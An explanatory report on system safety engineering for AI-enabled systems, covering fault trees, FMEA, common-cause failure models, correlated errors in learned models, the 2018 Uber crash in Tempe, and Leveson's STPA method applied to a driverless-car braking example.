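# System safety engineering for AI-enabled systems: how interactions between safety, security, software, hardware and people are modelled

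## What system safety engineering is

System safety engineering is the branch of engineering that treats accidents as a problem of the whole system. Its practitioners identify the dangerous states a system could enter, preferably before it is built, and then change the design, procedures or management to keep the system out of them. The field began in the American missile programmes of the 1950s and spread to spaceflight, aviation and other industries. Some researchers have recently applied its methods to systems that contain artificial intelligence.

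Accidents often result from interactions between parts, and each part may be working as its designers specified. An engineer who tests each part separately can easily fail to foresee such an accident.

### Basic terms

A *system* is a set of parts, called *components*, that work together for some purpose. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) counts people and the surrounding environment as components too. An *interaction* occurs when one component affects another in a way that changes what the whole system does. An *AI-enabled system* has at least one *learned component*, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

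A *loss* is an outcome that the people concerned will not accept. Engineers in this field count deaths and injuries as losses, but also a wrecked spacecraft, a polluted river or a leak of private data.

Leveson defines a *hazard* as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains that this definition is appealing because it limits attention to states the system should never be in, which designers can do something about. The US Department of Defense uses a wider definition, reproduced in a briefing from NDIA, a defence industry association, in which a hazard is any real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A thunderstorm would be a hazard under the military definition. Under Leveson's, the hazard is an aircraft being too close to the storm, which engineers can prevent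 even though they can't prevent the storm itself.

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) defines *reliability* as the probability that a thing does what its specification requires, over a stated time and under stated conditions. It defines *safety* as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. In practice, engineers accept some risk. *System Safety*, by Fairley, Pyster and Squires, cites the military standard's goal of "acceptable risk" within the limits of effectiveness, time and cost. *Security* is protection against losses that somebody causes on purpose, for instance by breaking into a computer.

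Reliability and safety are different properties, as train doors show. Leveson's book gives two safety rules for an automatic door: it must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, and it must open anywhere in an emergency. A door that opens every time it receives the command is perfectly reliable, but if a stray command arrives between stations, it will open while the train is at full speed. A door with a worn motor that sticks shut once a week is unreliable, but on an ordinary day the passengers behind it only miss their stop. If the carriage fills with smoke, the same stuck door can kill them. Leveson argues that tests can establish how reliable a spacecraft valve is, but that calling the valve "safe" means nothing unless one knows what surrounds it.

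Raising reliability can make an accident worse. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does, it bursts at a higher pressure and causes more damage.

### From missile silos to software

Between 1952 and 1966, the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, with 8,547 deaths. It blamed most of the accidents on pilots, but many engineers in the industry did not believe this. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2003) tentatively traces the term "system safety" to a 1954 seminar paper by C.O. Miller, an aviation safety specialist who wanted designers to use what accident investigators had learned.

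Ballistic missiles had no pilots, so their accidents could not be blamed on pilot error. In the Atlas and Titan programmes, each designer was responsible for his own part, and problems at the interfaces between parts went unnoticed. Within 18 months of the 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four blew up in their silos during tests. In one silo, the lift's designers had chosen counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, but had not considered that the crew would have to lower the missile, still fuelled, after an exercise. The first time a crew did this, the drive held until the last five feet, then the missile fell and exploded, widening the silo from 40 feet to about 100 feet across. A more durable lift of the same design would not have helped, because the design did not allow for lowering a fuelled missile.

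Until then, engineers had used a "fly-fix-fly" approach, in which they investigated each crash, fixed its cause and carried on. This was unsuitable for nuclear weapons, where even one accident was unacceptable. The Air Force published the first military specification on system safety in 1962. When it retired the Atlas F missile, it sped up the deployment of Minuteman, which became the first weapon with a formal safety programme written into its contract. NASA adopted system safety after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The Department of Defense issued its general standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969. A recent revision, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), covers both hardware and software.

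Civil aviation and nuclear power took a different approach, which Leveson does not call wrong. They used very reliable components, redundancy and independent barriers, and they changed their designs slowly, so lessons from past accidents stayed valid. Makers of AI-enabled systems are seldom in that position. A company that retrains a learned component every few weeks has little experience with the version now in use, so its situation is closer to that of the missile builders.

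Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer at the Risø National Laboratory, extended system safety beyond machinery to organisations. In a 1997 article, he described an organisation as moving within three boundaries. If it crosses the first it goes bankrupt, if it crosses the second its staff cannot carry the workload, and if it crosses the third it has accidents. Pressure to save money and effort pushes everyday work towards the accident boundary. Rasmussen also arranged the people involved in layers, from those who handle the dangerous process up to government. *Engineering a Safer World* includes his analysis of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The first officer was supposed to stay on deck until the bow doors were shut, but he went back to the wheelhouse early to keep to the timetable, as officers commonly did.

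Nancy Leveson brought software into system safety engineering. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she recalls that about a week into her first faculty job, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft phoned her about a torpedo with 15 microprocessors. She told him it sounded like a reliability problem, and he replied that it was a safety problem. She later argued that engineers could test the old electromechanical systems exhaustively and remove design errors before use, which left component failures as the main concern. Nobody can test a large body of software exhaustively, she argued, so design errors survive into use, and making components more reliable does not remove them. She went on to develop a hazard analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which treats safety as a control problem.

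Dobbe applies her lessons to AI and finds that researchers are again examining components one at a time. One of his examples is software that predicts where crime will occur. Its developers may correct the model's outputs for bias, but no change to the model will stop officers who already over-police some neighbourhoods from making more arrests there, and those arrests become the data for the next round of training.

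### Farahmand's case for modelling interactions

*A System Engineering Approach to AI Security and Safety* (Farahmand, 2023) makes a related argument. AI now operates cars, robots and medical devices, so a computer break-in can injure somebody, yet safety and security research have stayed divided. Safety researchers try to build vehicles that do not collide, while security researchers study particular attacks, such as tampering with the data that reach an algorithm.

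Farahmand's first recommendation is to study "the interaction, not the union" of safety and security. The union means examining each separately and adding up the results. A lock that keeps burglars out may also trap people in a fire, and separate reports on burglary and fire can both be sound without settling which need should give way. Farahmand asks for realistic computational models of three interactions that matter for AI, those between safety and security, between software and hardware, and between humans and automation. So far, he writes, computer scientists have worked mainly with electrical and computer engineers, largely on smart grids, and this has left transport, mechanical systems and buildings as easy targets.

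The second recommendation is to adopt the engineer's notion of safety "with an eye to the security measures". Engineers aim for a system that is safe enough, meaning that more safety would not be worth the money or the restrictions on the service. Structural engineers make this idea precise with *limit states*, conditions beyond which a structure is no longer useful or no longer safe. In the simplest textbook form, they write g = R − S, where R is the load a beam can bear and S is the load on it, and calculate the probability that g falls below zero. Farahmand contrasts this approach with that of a security community that has spent decades trying to build perfectly dependable systems and to put a "verified stamp" on them with formal logic.

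The contrast is too neat. He offers no survey of security practice, much of which consists of ranking risks and patching the worst. Security researchers also have a reason to want proof. Attackers search for weaknesses, so they may find on the first day a fault that chance would trigger once in a million hours. Leveson separately warns that probabilities breed complacency when they look reassuring but leave out design errors and interactions between working parts. "Good enough" is therefore a usable standard only if the calculation behind it includes those interactions.

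Third, Farahmand recommends *causal abstraction*, which means describing a system at several levels of detail and asking at each level what would happen if a variable were set to a chosen value. His simplified example involves a suspect braking system and a cyberattack that may have caused both the braking fault and the crash. This approach conflicts with the system safety tradition. Dobbe, following Leveson, holds that chains of causes draw attention to technical faults and operator errors and away from the organisation around them, and he prefers to specify constraints that the whole system must meet. Farahmand's five-page paper does not test the causal approach on a real system, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

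### The braking example

This report uses one constructed case to compare the methods. A driverless car is travelling down a city street at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from between parked vans. Cameras and a radar record the scene. A pedestrian detector, a neural network trained on labelled street images, turns the recordings into a list of people and their positions. The braking controller, a conventional program, compares those positions with the car's path and speed and sends commands to the brakes. If the car's software cannot resolve a situation, it sends a request to a remote assistant, a person in an operations centre who looks at the video and tells the car to wait or to proceed. The manufacturer updates the detector and the controller over the mobile network.

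The loss to prevent is the death or injury of the pedestrian, or of someone in a following car after a needless emergency stop. The main hazard is that the pedestrian is in the car's path and the gap between them is shorter than the stopping distance. For speed v, delay t before the brakes bite and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 21 metres to stop. With a delay of one second, it needs about 28. In limit-state terms, g is the gap minus the stopping distance d, so the extra half-second reduces g by about seven metres, whether the delay arises in the detector, the processor or an assistant's slow reply. This can happen even when the brakes work. Leveson remarks in *Engineering a Safer World* that when a driver brakes too late, nobody would say that the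 brakes had failed.

All three of Farahmand's pairs are present. An intruder could tamper with an update, a processor error could alter the detector's output without triggering an alarm, and the assistant could think the car has stopped when it is still rolling.

In a similar real case in May 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators, whose report Dobbe quotes, found that the designers had not built the system to identify a lorry crossing its path, and that the design let drivers take their attention off the road for long periods. By the engineering definition, a system has not failed if it misses something it was not specified to detect.

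### Fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis

A *fault tree* starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. H.A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised the method in 1962 for the Minuteman launch system. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an update of the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), sets out the procedure. For the car, the top event might be "does not brake for the pedestrian". An OR gate below it joins causes that are each sufficient alone: no usable sensor data, a missed detection, no command from the controller, or failed brakes. If the detector can work with either the cameras or the radar, "no usable sensor data" sits above an AND gate, because both must drop out together. Analysts then list the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. A set with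 only one member, such as failed brakes, marks a weak point. To estimate the probability of the top event, analysts multiply the probabilities of the events within each set and add the results across sets. If the cameras and the radar each drop out on one trip in a thousand, the pair contributes one in a million, provided that the two are independent. A *common-cause failure*, such as slush covering both sensors on one trip in ten thousand, makes the true figure about a hundred times larger.

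*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from the part to the system. The analyst lists in a table every component, every way it can fail, and what each failure does to the whole. NASA gives the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of one in a thousand. Ninety per cent of failures leave the amplifier "open", which is harmless while the other one works. Five per cent are short circuits, which disable the system, and the analyst cautiously treats the remaining five per cent as equally serious. Adding up the critical entries gives a probability of 2 in 10,000 that a single fault disables the system, a tenth of the figure if every failure were assumed to do so. The table considers one fault at a time, so it omits the case where both amplifiers fail open together, which would also stop the system. The Department of Defense's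 *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) extended the method by having analysts also rank each failure by severity.

Both methods start with something going wrong. Under NASA's handbook, a fault tree can include software errors, human errors and "any other pertinent events", so an analyst can add a dangerous interaction they have thought of. But the tree contains only events the analyst considered realistic, and each event either happens or does not, which suits a burst pipe better than a detector that is slightly late. Suppose the detector and the controller each take half a second, as their specifications allow, and the car needs 28 metres to stop for a pedestrian 25 metres away. The car would not stop in time, yet an analyst listing component failures would find none.

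## Why safe parts can make an unsafe system

An engineer who tests parts one at a time and then combines the results assumes that each part will behave in the finished system as it did on the test bench, and that the failure of one part does not make the failure of another more likely. Both assumptions hold well enough for the bulbs in a car's two headlights. A factory can test thousands of bulbs, find how many burn out in a year, and work out how often a driver will lose both on the same night.

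Dobbe argues that engineers can seldom understand an AI-enabled system by studying its parts separately, because the parts affect one another too much. Statistics alone can seldom describe the system either, because its behaviour is not random enough. System theorists call this combination *organised complexity*.

### How the assumptions break

In the braking example, slush covers both the cameras and the radar, so their failures share a cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies faults in cameras, radar and lidar (laser-based distance sensors), accepts that for some disturbances it is fair to assume sensors fail independently. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera while the radar keeps measuring distances. The assumption can fail when a software fault freezes or delays sensor data before the car combines it. It can also fail when bad weather coincides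 with a worn or displaced sensor, because the symptoms may look like ordinary street clutter.

Feedback can make a part behave differently in a system than it does alone. Suppose the car brakes hard and its nose dips. This tilts the camera down, so the pedestrian's head and shoulders leave the picture and the detector stops detecting her. The controller then releases the brakes, the nose rises, and she reappears a few metres closer. Testing the detector on recorded video would not reveal this problem, because the detector's output does not move the camera in a recording.

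Two parts can also be designed with different assumptions about the data that pass between them. If the detector gives distances from the camera, which sits two metres behind the front bumper, and the controller treats them as distances from the bumper, the controller will overestimate every gap by two metres. Both programs can still pass their own tests. Delays cause similar errors. At 50 km/h the car covers almost 14 metres a second, so a position that reaches the controller 0.2 seconds late is wrong by nearly three metres, even if it was exact when the detector calculated it.

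Finally, parts compete for shared resources. The detector might run on the same processor as the program that compresses video for the remote assistant. A crowded street gives both more work, so the detector slows down where there are the most pedestrians.

### The beta-factor calculation

Engineers have a simple way to put a number on shared causes. In the earlier example, the cameras and the radar each dropped out with probability p = 1 in 1,000, and independence put the chance of losing both at p², or one in a million. The *beta-factor model* assumes instead that a fraction β of each sensor's failures comes from causes that disable both. The probability of losing both is then

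P = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With β at 5 per cent, the shared causes contribute 5 in 100,000 and the independent failures about 0.09 in 100,000. The total is roughly fifty times what it would be if the sensors were independent.

The more reliable the sensors are, the larger the factor by which assuming independent failures understates the risk. If each sensor failed only once in 10,000, that factor would be about five hundred. Adding a third sensor would hardly help. If three sensors each failed once in 1,000 and their failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion. Under the beta-factor model, the figure stays near 5 in 100,000 because the shared causes disable all three.

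Five per cent is realistic for hardware. *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, from the functional safety company exida, gives the ranges in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, as 0.5 to 5 per cent for programmable electronics and 1 to 10 per cent for field equipment. The model is crude because it assumes that every shared cause disables all the redundant components. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* explains several alternatives and traces the first guideline on modelling such failures to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety.

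### Learned components share more of their errors

A learned component misses a pedestrian because the image differs in some way from what it learned in training, not because a part has worn out. It will normally miss her again if it receives the same image. Two copies of one detector behind the same camera are therefore no safer than one, which amounts to a β of 100 per cent. Two different networks do better, but if both learned from similar street scenes, and few of those scenes show someone pushing a bicycle at night, both are likely to be weak on that case.

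In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured how often two detectors missed the same objects. Their errors should be unusually independent, since one detector used only cameras and the other only lidar. Both were run on recorded street scenes containing 187,544 labelled objects. Within ten metres of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7 per cent of the objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6 per cent. Both would have missed 2.9 per cent if their errors were independent, but they actually both missed 5.2 per cent. Fitting the beta-factor formula to these numbers gives a β of about 19 per cent.

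The overlap was greater when pedestrians at all distances were included. Both detectors missed the same 37 per cent of pedestrians, and the camera detector missed nearly three-quarters of those that the lidar detector missed. Distance is probably one of the shared causes, because a far-off person covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses. The misses include people whom a detector noticed but put in the wrong place. The figures overstate the danger in one respect, because they count misses in single frames and a moving car gets many frames, although one detector's errors can persist from frame to frame.

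*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) sets out the limits of recovering the lost objects by having several detectors vote. Suppose two detectors process an image of a street with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. A voting rule that requires agreement reports only the person. A rule that accepts anything either detector reports also includes the bicycle, but no voting rule can find the dog. This second rule also lets through every false alarm from either detector, and in a car a false alarm can cause an unnecessary emergency stop.

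Language models have given researchers far more data on shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have given 33 per cent. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. These percentages are not values of β, because they leave out the questions that only one model got wrong. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models that all gave the right answer would be marked wrong.

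*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how correlated errors can limit the accuracy of a majority vote. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 80 per cent of the time would have been correct on more than 99 per cent of questions.

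Choosing models that differ from one another makes shared failures somewhat less likely. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a compression program to estimate how differently 38 models write, then checked how often pairs of them made the same mistakes on ten other tests. On a scale where zero is chance and one is the maximum, shared failure was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar, about half as much but still above chance.

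### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to the board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 71 km/h.

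| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating with unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
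| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel at about 63 km/h |

Whenever the software changed the object's classification, it discarded the object's past positions. It therefore treated the object as new each time and never detected that the pedestrian was walking across the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians who intended to cross away from a crosswalk.

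Uber had added the one-second wait because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the human operator took over, but it did not alert her when the wait began. If the car could not avoid a crash within the software's braking limits after that second, it would only slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

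The Volvo came from the factory with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritize one system's commands if both sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. With the factory system on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

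The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Until a few months earlier, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. After a tablet made logging simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which also allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Uber's test division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

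Several of these choices had sensible reasons. A test car that brakes hard for obstacles that aren't there can cause a crash behind it, and NTSB accepts that briefly holding back a manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective". Two systems that compete for the same brakes are a hazard, and a simpler logging task needs fewer people. But the delay depended on an alert operator, and switching off Volvo's braking left the car dependent on software that braked less readily. Removing the second person meant losing someone who might have noticed the danger or the phone. A reviewer who approved each change separately, assuming the rest of the system was unchanged, could have missed their combined effect.

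The crosswalk omission, by contrast, was a plain mistake in one part, and a good review of that part should have caught it. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing mid-block.

Removing only the one-second wait would have achieved little, because the software also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at around 50 km/h if it had begun to brake under that limit 1.2 seconds before impact. Full braking of 7 metres per second squared from the same moment would have cut the speed to just under 30 km/h. After the crash, Uber removed the wait, raised the limit, kept each object's history when its classification changed and put a second person back in the car. It also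 moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands took priority.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision, Arizona's lax oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing causes. That ranking puts the person nearest the crash first, though the NTSB's own analysis shows that her lapse was foreseeable because people are poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails.

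### Are such accidents inevitable?

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. He sorted systems by two properties. In a *complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, events follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people there have time to deal with problems. Perrow thought that in a system with both properties, such as a nuclear power station, small failures would sooner or later combine into a disaster. He had studied the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the command to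 close.

Perrow added that safety devices can make matters worse because each one brings new interactions. The conflict between the two braking systems in Tempe fits his argument well. But the conflict was not inevitable. It was unfinished engineering work, which Uber and Volvo completed within months once they had a reason to.

The best-known reply came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied organisations that ran dangerous, complex operations with very few accidents. They called these *high-reliability organisations*, and their examples were air traffic control, a nuclear power station and US Navy aircraft carriers. On a carrier's deck, crews train constantly, several people watch each landing, and in a crisis authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor can stop flight operations.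 After the crash, Uber introduced a version of that rule that lets any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern.

Cook, a doctor, combines elements of both views in his short treatise *How Complex Systems Fail*. He says that complex systems are unavoidably hazardous and always run with some parts broken, and that they keep working because skilled people constantly adjust them. He offers these as observations, with little supporting data.

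Neither theory is easy to test. Perrow gave no accident rate, so a long safe record cannot refute his theory. The Berkeley group chose organisations that had already succeeded, and a navy can afford more staff and training than most companies. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow. In one incident in October 1962, a guard in Duluth mistook a bear for a saboteur and raised the alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm became an order to launch armed fighters from another airfield, and an officer stopped them before take-off. Perrow's two properties are still useful to designers because designers can change them. For example, a car that slows down when it cannot classify an object ahead loosens the coupling by giving everyone more time.

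### The case for part-by-part methods

DNV's *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, an essay on assuring the safety of complex systems, overstates the case against part-by-part methods. It argues that methods such as FMEA contain no model of how the system behaves, so analysts can only look for dangers where they have found them before. That is a fair criticism of an FMEA done by rote. But fault trees can include interactions as well as broken parts, and reliability engineers developed the beta-factor model because they saw that failures were not independent. Aircraft engineers also carry out a separate *common cause analysis* to check, for instance, whether a burst tyre could cut several hydraulic lines that run close together.

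Commercial jet aviation, which relies heavily on these methods, now has fewer than one fatal accident per million flights. The methods are not the only reason, because airlines also train their crews intensively, investigate accidents thoroughly and change designs slowly, but nobody has shown that aviation would have done better without them. Reliable parts matter in the car too, since even perfect coordination between the detector, the controller and the assistant will not stop it if the brakes have failed. DNV itself concedes in a footnote that reliable components and redundancy can be important for safety, and objects only to treating them as sufficient.

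Analysts cannot examine every interaction between parts, so they have to choose in advance which ones to study. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. These counts exclude interactions among three or more parts and the different states each part can be in.

Even when analysts include an interaction in a model, they can give it the wrong probability. An analyst at Uber could have drawn a fault tree in which an AND gate joined "software does not brake in time" to "operator does not intervene". If the analyst had assumed that the operator would miss one emergency in a thousand, the calculated risk would have looked low. The real operator spent about a third of the drive looking down. The two events were also not independent, because the operator had less reason to watch the software when it made fewer mistakes.

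## Modelling a system as control loops and linked activities

An analyst can add a harmful interaction to a fault tree only after thinking of it. Two newer methods help analysts find such interactions by describing how the system normally works before looking for what could go wrong. Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA, represents a system as control loops, while the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) represents it as activities that depend on one another.

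### Leveson's accident model

STPA is based on Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this model, safety means keeping a process within limits, known as *safety constraints*. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and the pressure in a deep well must stay below a safe level. A *controller* enforces these limits and may be a program, a pilot, a company or a regulator. It acts on the process through commands, called *control actions*, and receives *feedback*, which is information about their effects. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate. A broken part is one possible reason, so the model covers the accidents in an ordinary fault tree as well as those in which every part worked.

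A controller also needs a *process model*, a picture of the state of what it controls. A person's process model is a set of beliefs, while a program's may be a few stored values, such as an aircraft's speed and whether its wheels are on the ground. Google engineers, writing for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, trace this idea to W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics. According to Ashby, a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of it and a way to observe it.

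The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to show how a wrong process model can cause an accident. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected using sensors in the legs. These sensors also gave brief false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew this, but the software's requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. Its programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. The sensors had behaved as expected and the software had met its requirements.

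More than one controller can be wrong about the state of the system at once. In 2012, a Tupolev airliner landed so softly in a Moscow crosswind that the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate, so the software treated the aircraft as still flying and kept the thrust reversers shut. The pilots assumed that the reversers had opened as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up instead and hit a highway embankment.

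Missing feedback can also change how people behave. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator that used the same pedals as the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so the pilots pressed harder and longer than necessary. Adding the dip to the software was a better remedy than fitting stronger pedals.

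### The four steps of STPA

Analysts start an STPA by agreeing on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The braking example already has its losses and its main hazard, the *short gap*, in which the gap to the pedestrian is shorter than the stopping distance. A second hazard is the *sudden stop*, in which the car slows so sharply that the vehicle behind cannot stop in time. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing "brake failure" as a hazard. It is one possible cause of a short gap, and an analyst who starts with it may overlook the others.

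Analysts invert each hazard to get a constraint. The car must keep the gap longer than its stopping distance, and it must not brake harder than the situation requires. Analysts can also add constraints for when a hazard has already occurred. For example, if the gap is too short, the car must still lose as much speed as it can before the impact. The software in Uber's test car had no such rule when the car struck the pedestrian in Tempe.

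The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what. Commands point downwards and feedback points upwards. For the car, its main contents are:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Software updates | Reports of crashes and emergency stops |
| Remote assistant | Wait or proceed | Video and the car's reported speed |
| Braking controller | Brake, with a stated force | List of people and their positions, wheel speed |

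The pedestrian detector sits on the feedback path, where it supplies most of the braking controller's process model. It is not drawn as a controller because it gives no commands. Drawing the structure can be enough to expose a weakness. If the detector misses a pedestrian who then jumps clear, there is no crash and no emergency stop, so the manufacturer receives no report. Its engineers could then conclude that the detector works well on streets where it is missing people.

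The diagram shows which commands and feedback the designers intend to provide. Analysts later examine the possibility that commands will not be obeyed or that feedback will be incorrect.

In the third step, analysts take each command and look for *unsafe control actions*, the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. A controller can fail to give a command when the system needs it, give it when it is harmful, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for the wrong length of time. For "brake", the results might be:

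| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not brake while a pedestrian is in the car's path | Short gap |
| Not given | The controller does not brake while the car is going too fast to stop within the stretch of road its sensors can see | Short gap |
| Given | The controller brakes hard while the road ahead is empty and another car is close behind | Sudden stop |
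| Given | The controller brakes too gently while a pedestrian is in the car's path | Short gap |
| Wrong time | The controller starts braking only after the gap has become shorter than the stopping distance | Short gap |
| Wrong duration | The controller stops braking while the car is still rolling towards the pedestrian | Short gap |

Each entry describes the actual situation on the road. If the controller braked because the detector mistook a shadow for a person, that mistake is a cause and belongs in the fourth step.

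Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible for the ways a controller can misuse a command, but not for the circumstances in which the misuse occurs. An analyst who never thinks about a blocked view will leave out the second row of the table, and nothing in the method will reveal the omission. Nobody can therefore show that an STPA has found every hazard. The same is true of a fault tree, but the word "complete" may lead readers of an STPA to overlook this limit.

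The table also contains a conflict, because a controller that brakes more readily will miss fewer pedestrians but make more needless emergency stops. STPA gives no probabilities, so designers cannot use it alone to decide how to balance these errors. Leveson and Thomas defend this by pointing out that probabilities assume random events, and that software and people do not fail at random. That is a good reason not to invent a probability that somebody forgot a requirement, but a weaker reason to do without figures for false alarms, which the manufacturer can count on test drives. A sensible manufacturer would use STPA to decide what to count, and then use the counts to set the braking threshold.

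One advantage of leaving out probabilities is that analysts list an unsafe control action even if a safeguard exists, as the handbook requires. In the Tempe case, they would have listed the software's failure to brake no matter how attentive they assumed the operator to be. The disadvantage is a long list, which analysts can rank by the severity of the losses but not by how likely they are.

### Two accidents without a failed part

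The fourth step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe control action could happen. A controller might break down, follow a flawed rule, receive a harmful command from another controller or have a wrong process model. Analysts also consider how a correct command could fail to reach the brakes. In a security analysis, they also consider whether an attacker could cause any of these failures.

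The parked vans hide everyone on the pavement as the car approaches at 50 km/h. The detector correctly reports that no people are visible by sending the controller an empty list, as it would on an open road with nobody nearby. The controller is programmed to treat an empty list as a clear road, so it keeps its speed. A pedestrian then steps out 12 metres ahead. Even if the car starts braking half a second later, it will hit her at about 40 km/h. This happens although the detector has missed no visible pedestrian and the brakes work perfectly.

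In this scenario, a more accurate detector would not have prevented the accident, because the pedestrian was not in the image. The first design requirement is therefore that the detector must report which areas are hidden from it, and the controller must keep the car slow enough to stop before anyone could emerge from them. With 12 metres of clear road, the stopping-distance formula gives a limit of just under 36 km/h. On a street with 300 metres of parked vans, the lower speed would add just over eight seconds to the journey.

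The other scenario is adapted from an aircraft brake example in the handbook. The car is braking hard on a wet road, and its wheels lock for an instant before the anti-lock system releases them. The sensors correctly report that the wheels are not turning. The controller is programmed to treat zero wheel speed as a sign that the car has stopped, so it ends the emergency stop and releases the brakes. If the car is still sliding at 20 km/h, half a second without braking takes it nearly three metres closer to the pedestrian.

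Here the controller must keep braking until a measurement that does not depend on the wheels, such as movement in the camera image, also shows that the car has stopped. A second wheel sensor would not help, because it would also read zero speed.

In the article for USENIX, Google describes a real outage in which a program also acted correctly on bad feedback. The program monitored how much computing capacity each internal service used and reduced the allowance of any service that consistently used less than its share. In 2021, it received usage figures for a critical service that were far too low, so it calculated a new allowance well below what the service was actually using. The program waited several weeks before making the cut to give people time to object, but it did not notify anyone that the cut was pending. The cut caused a significant outage.

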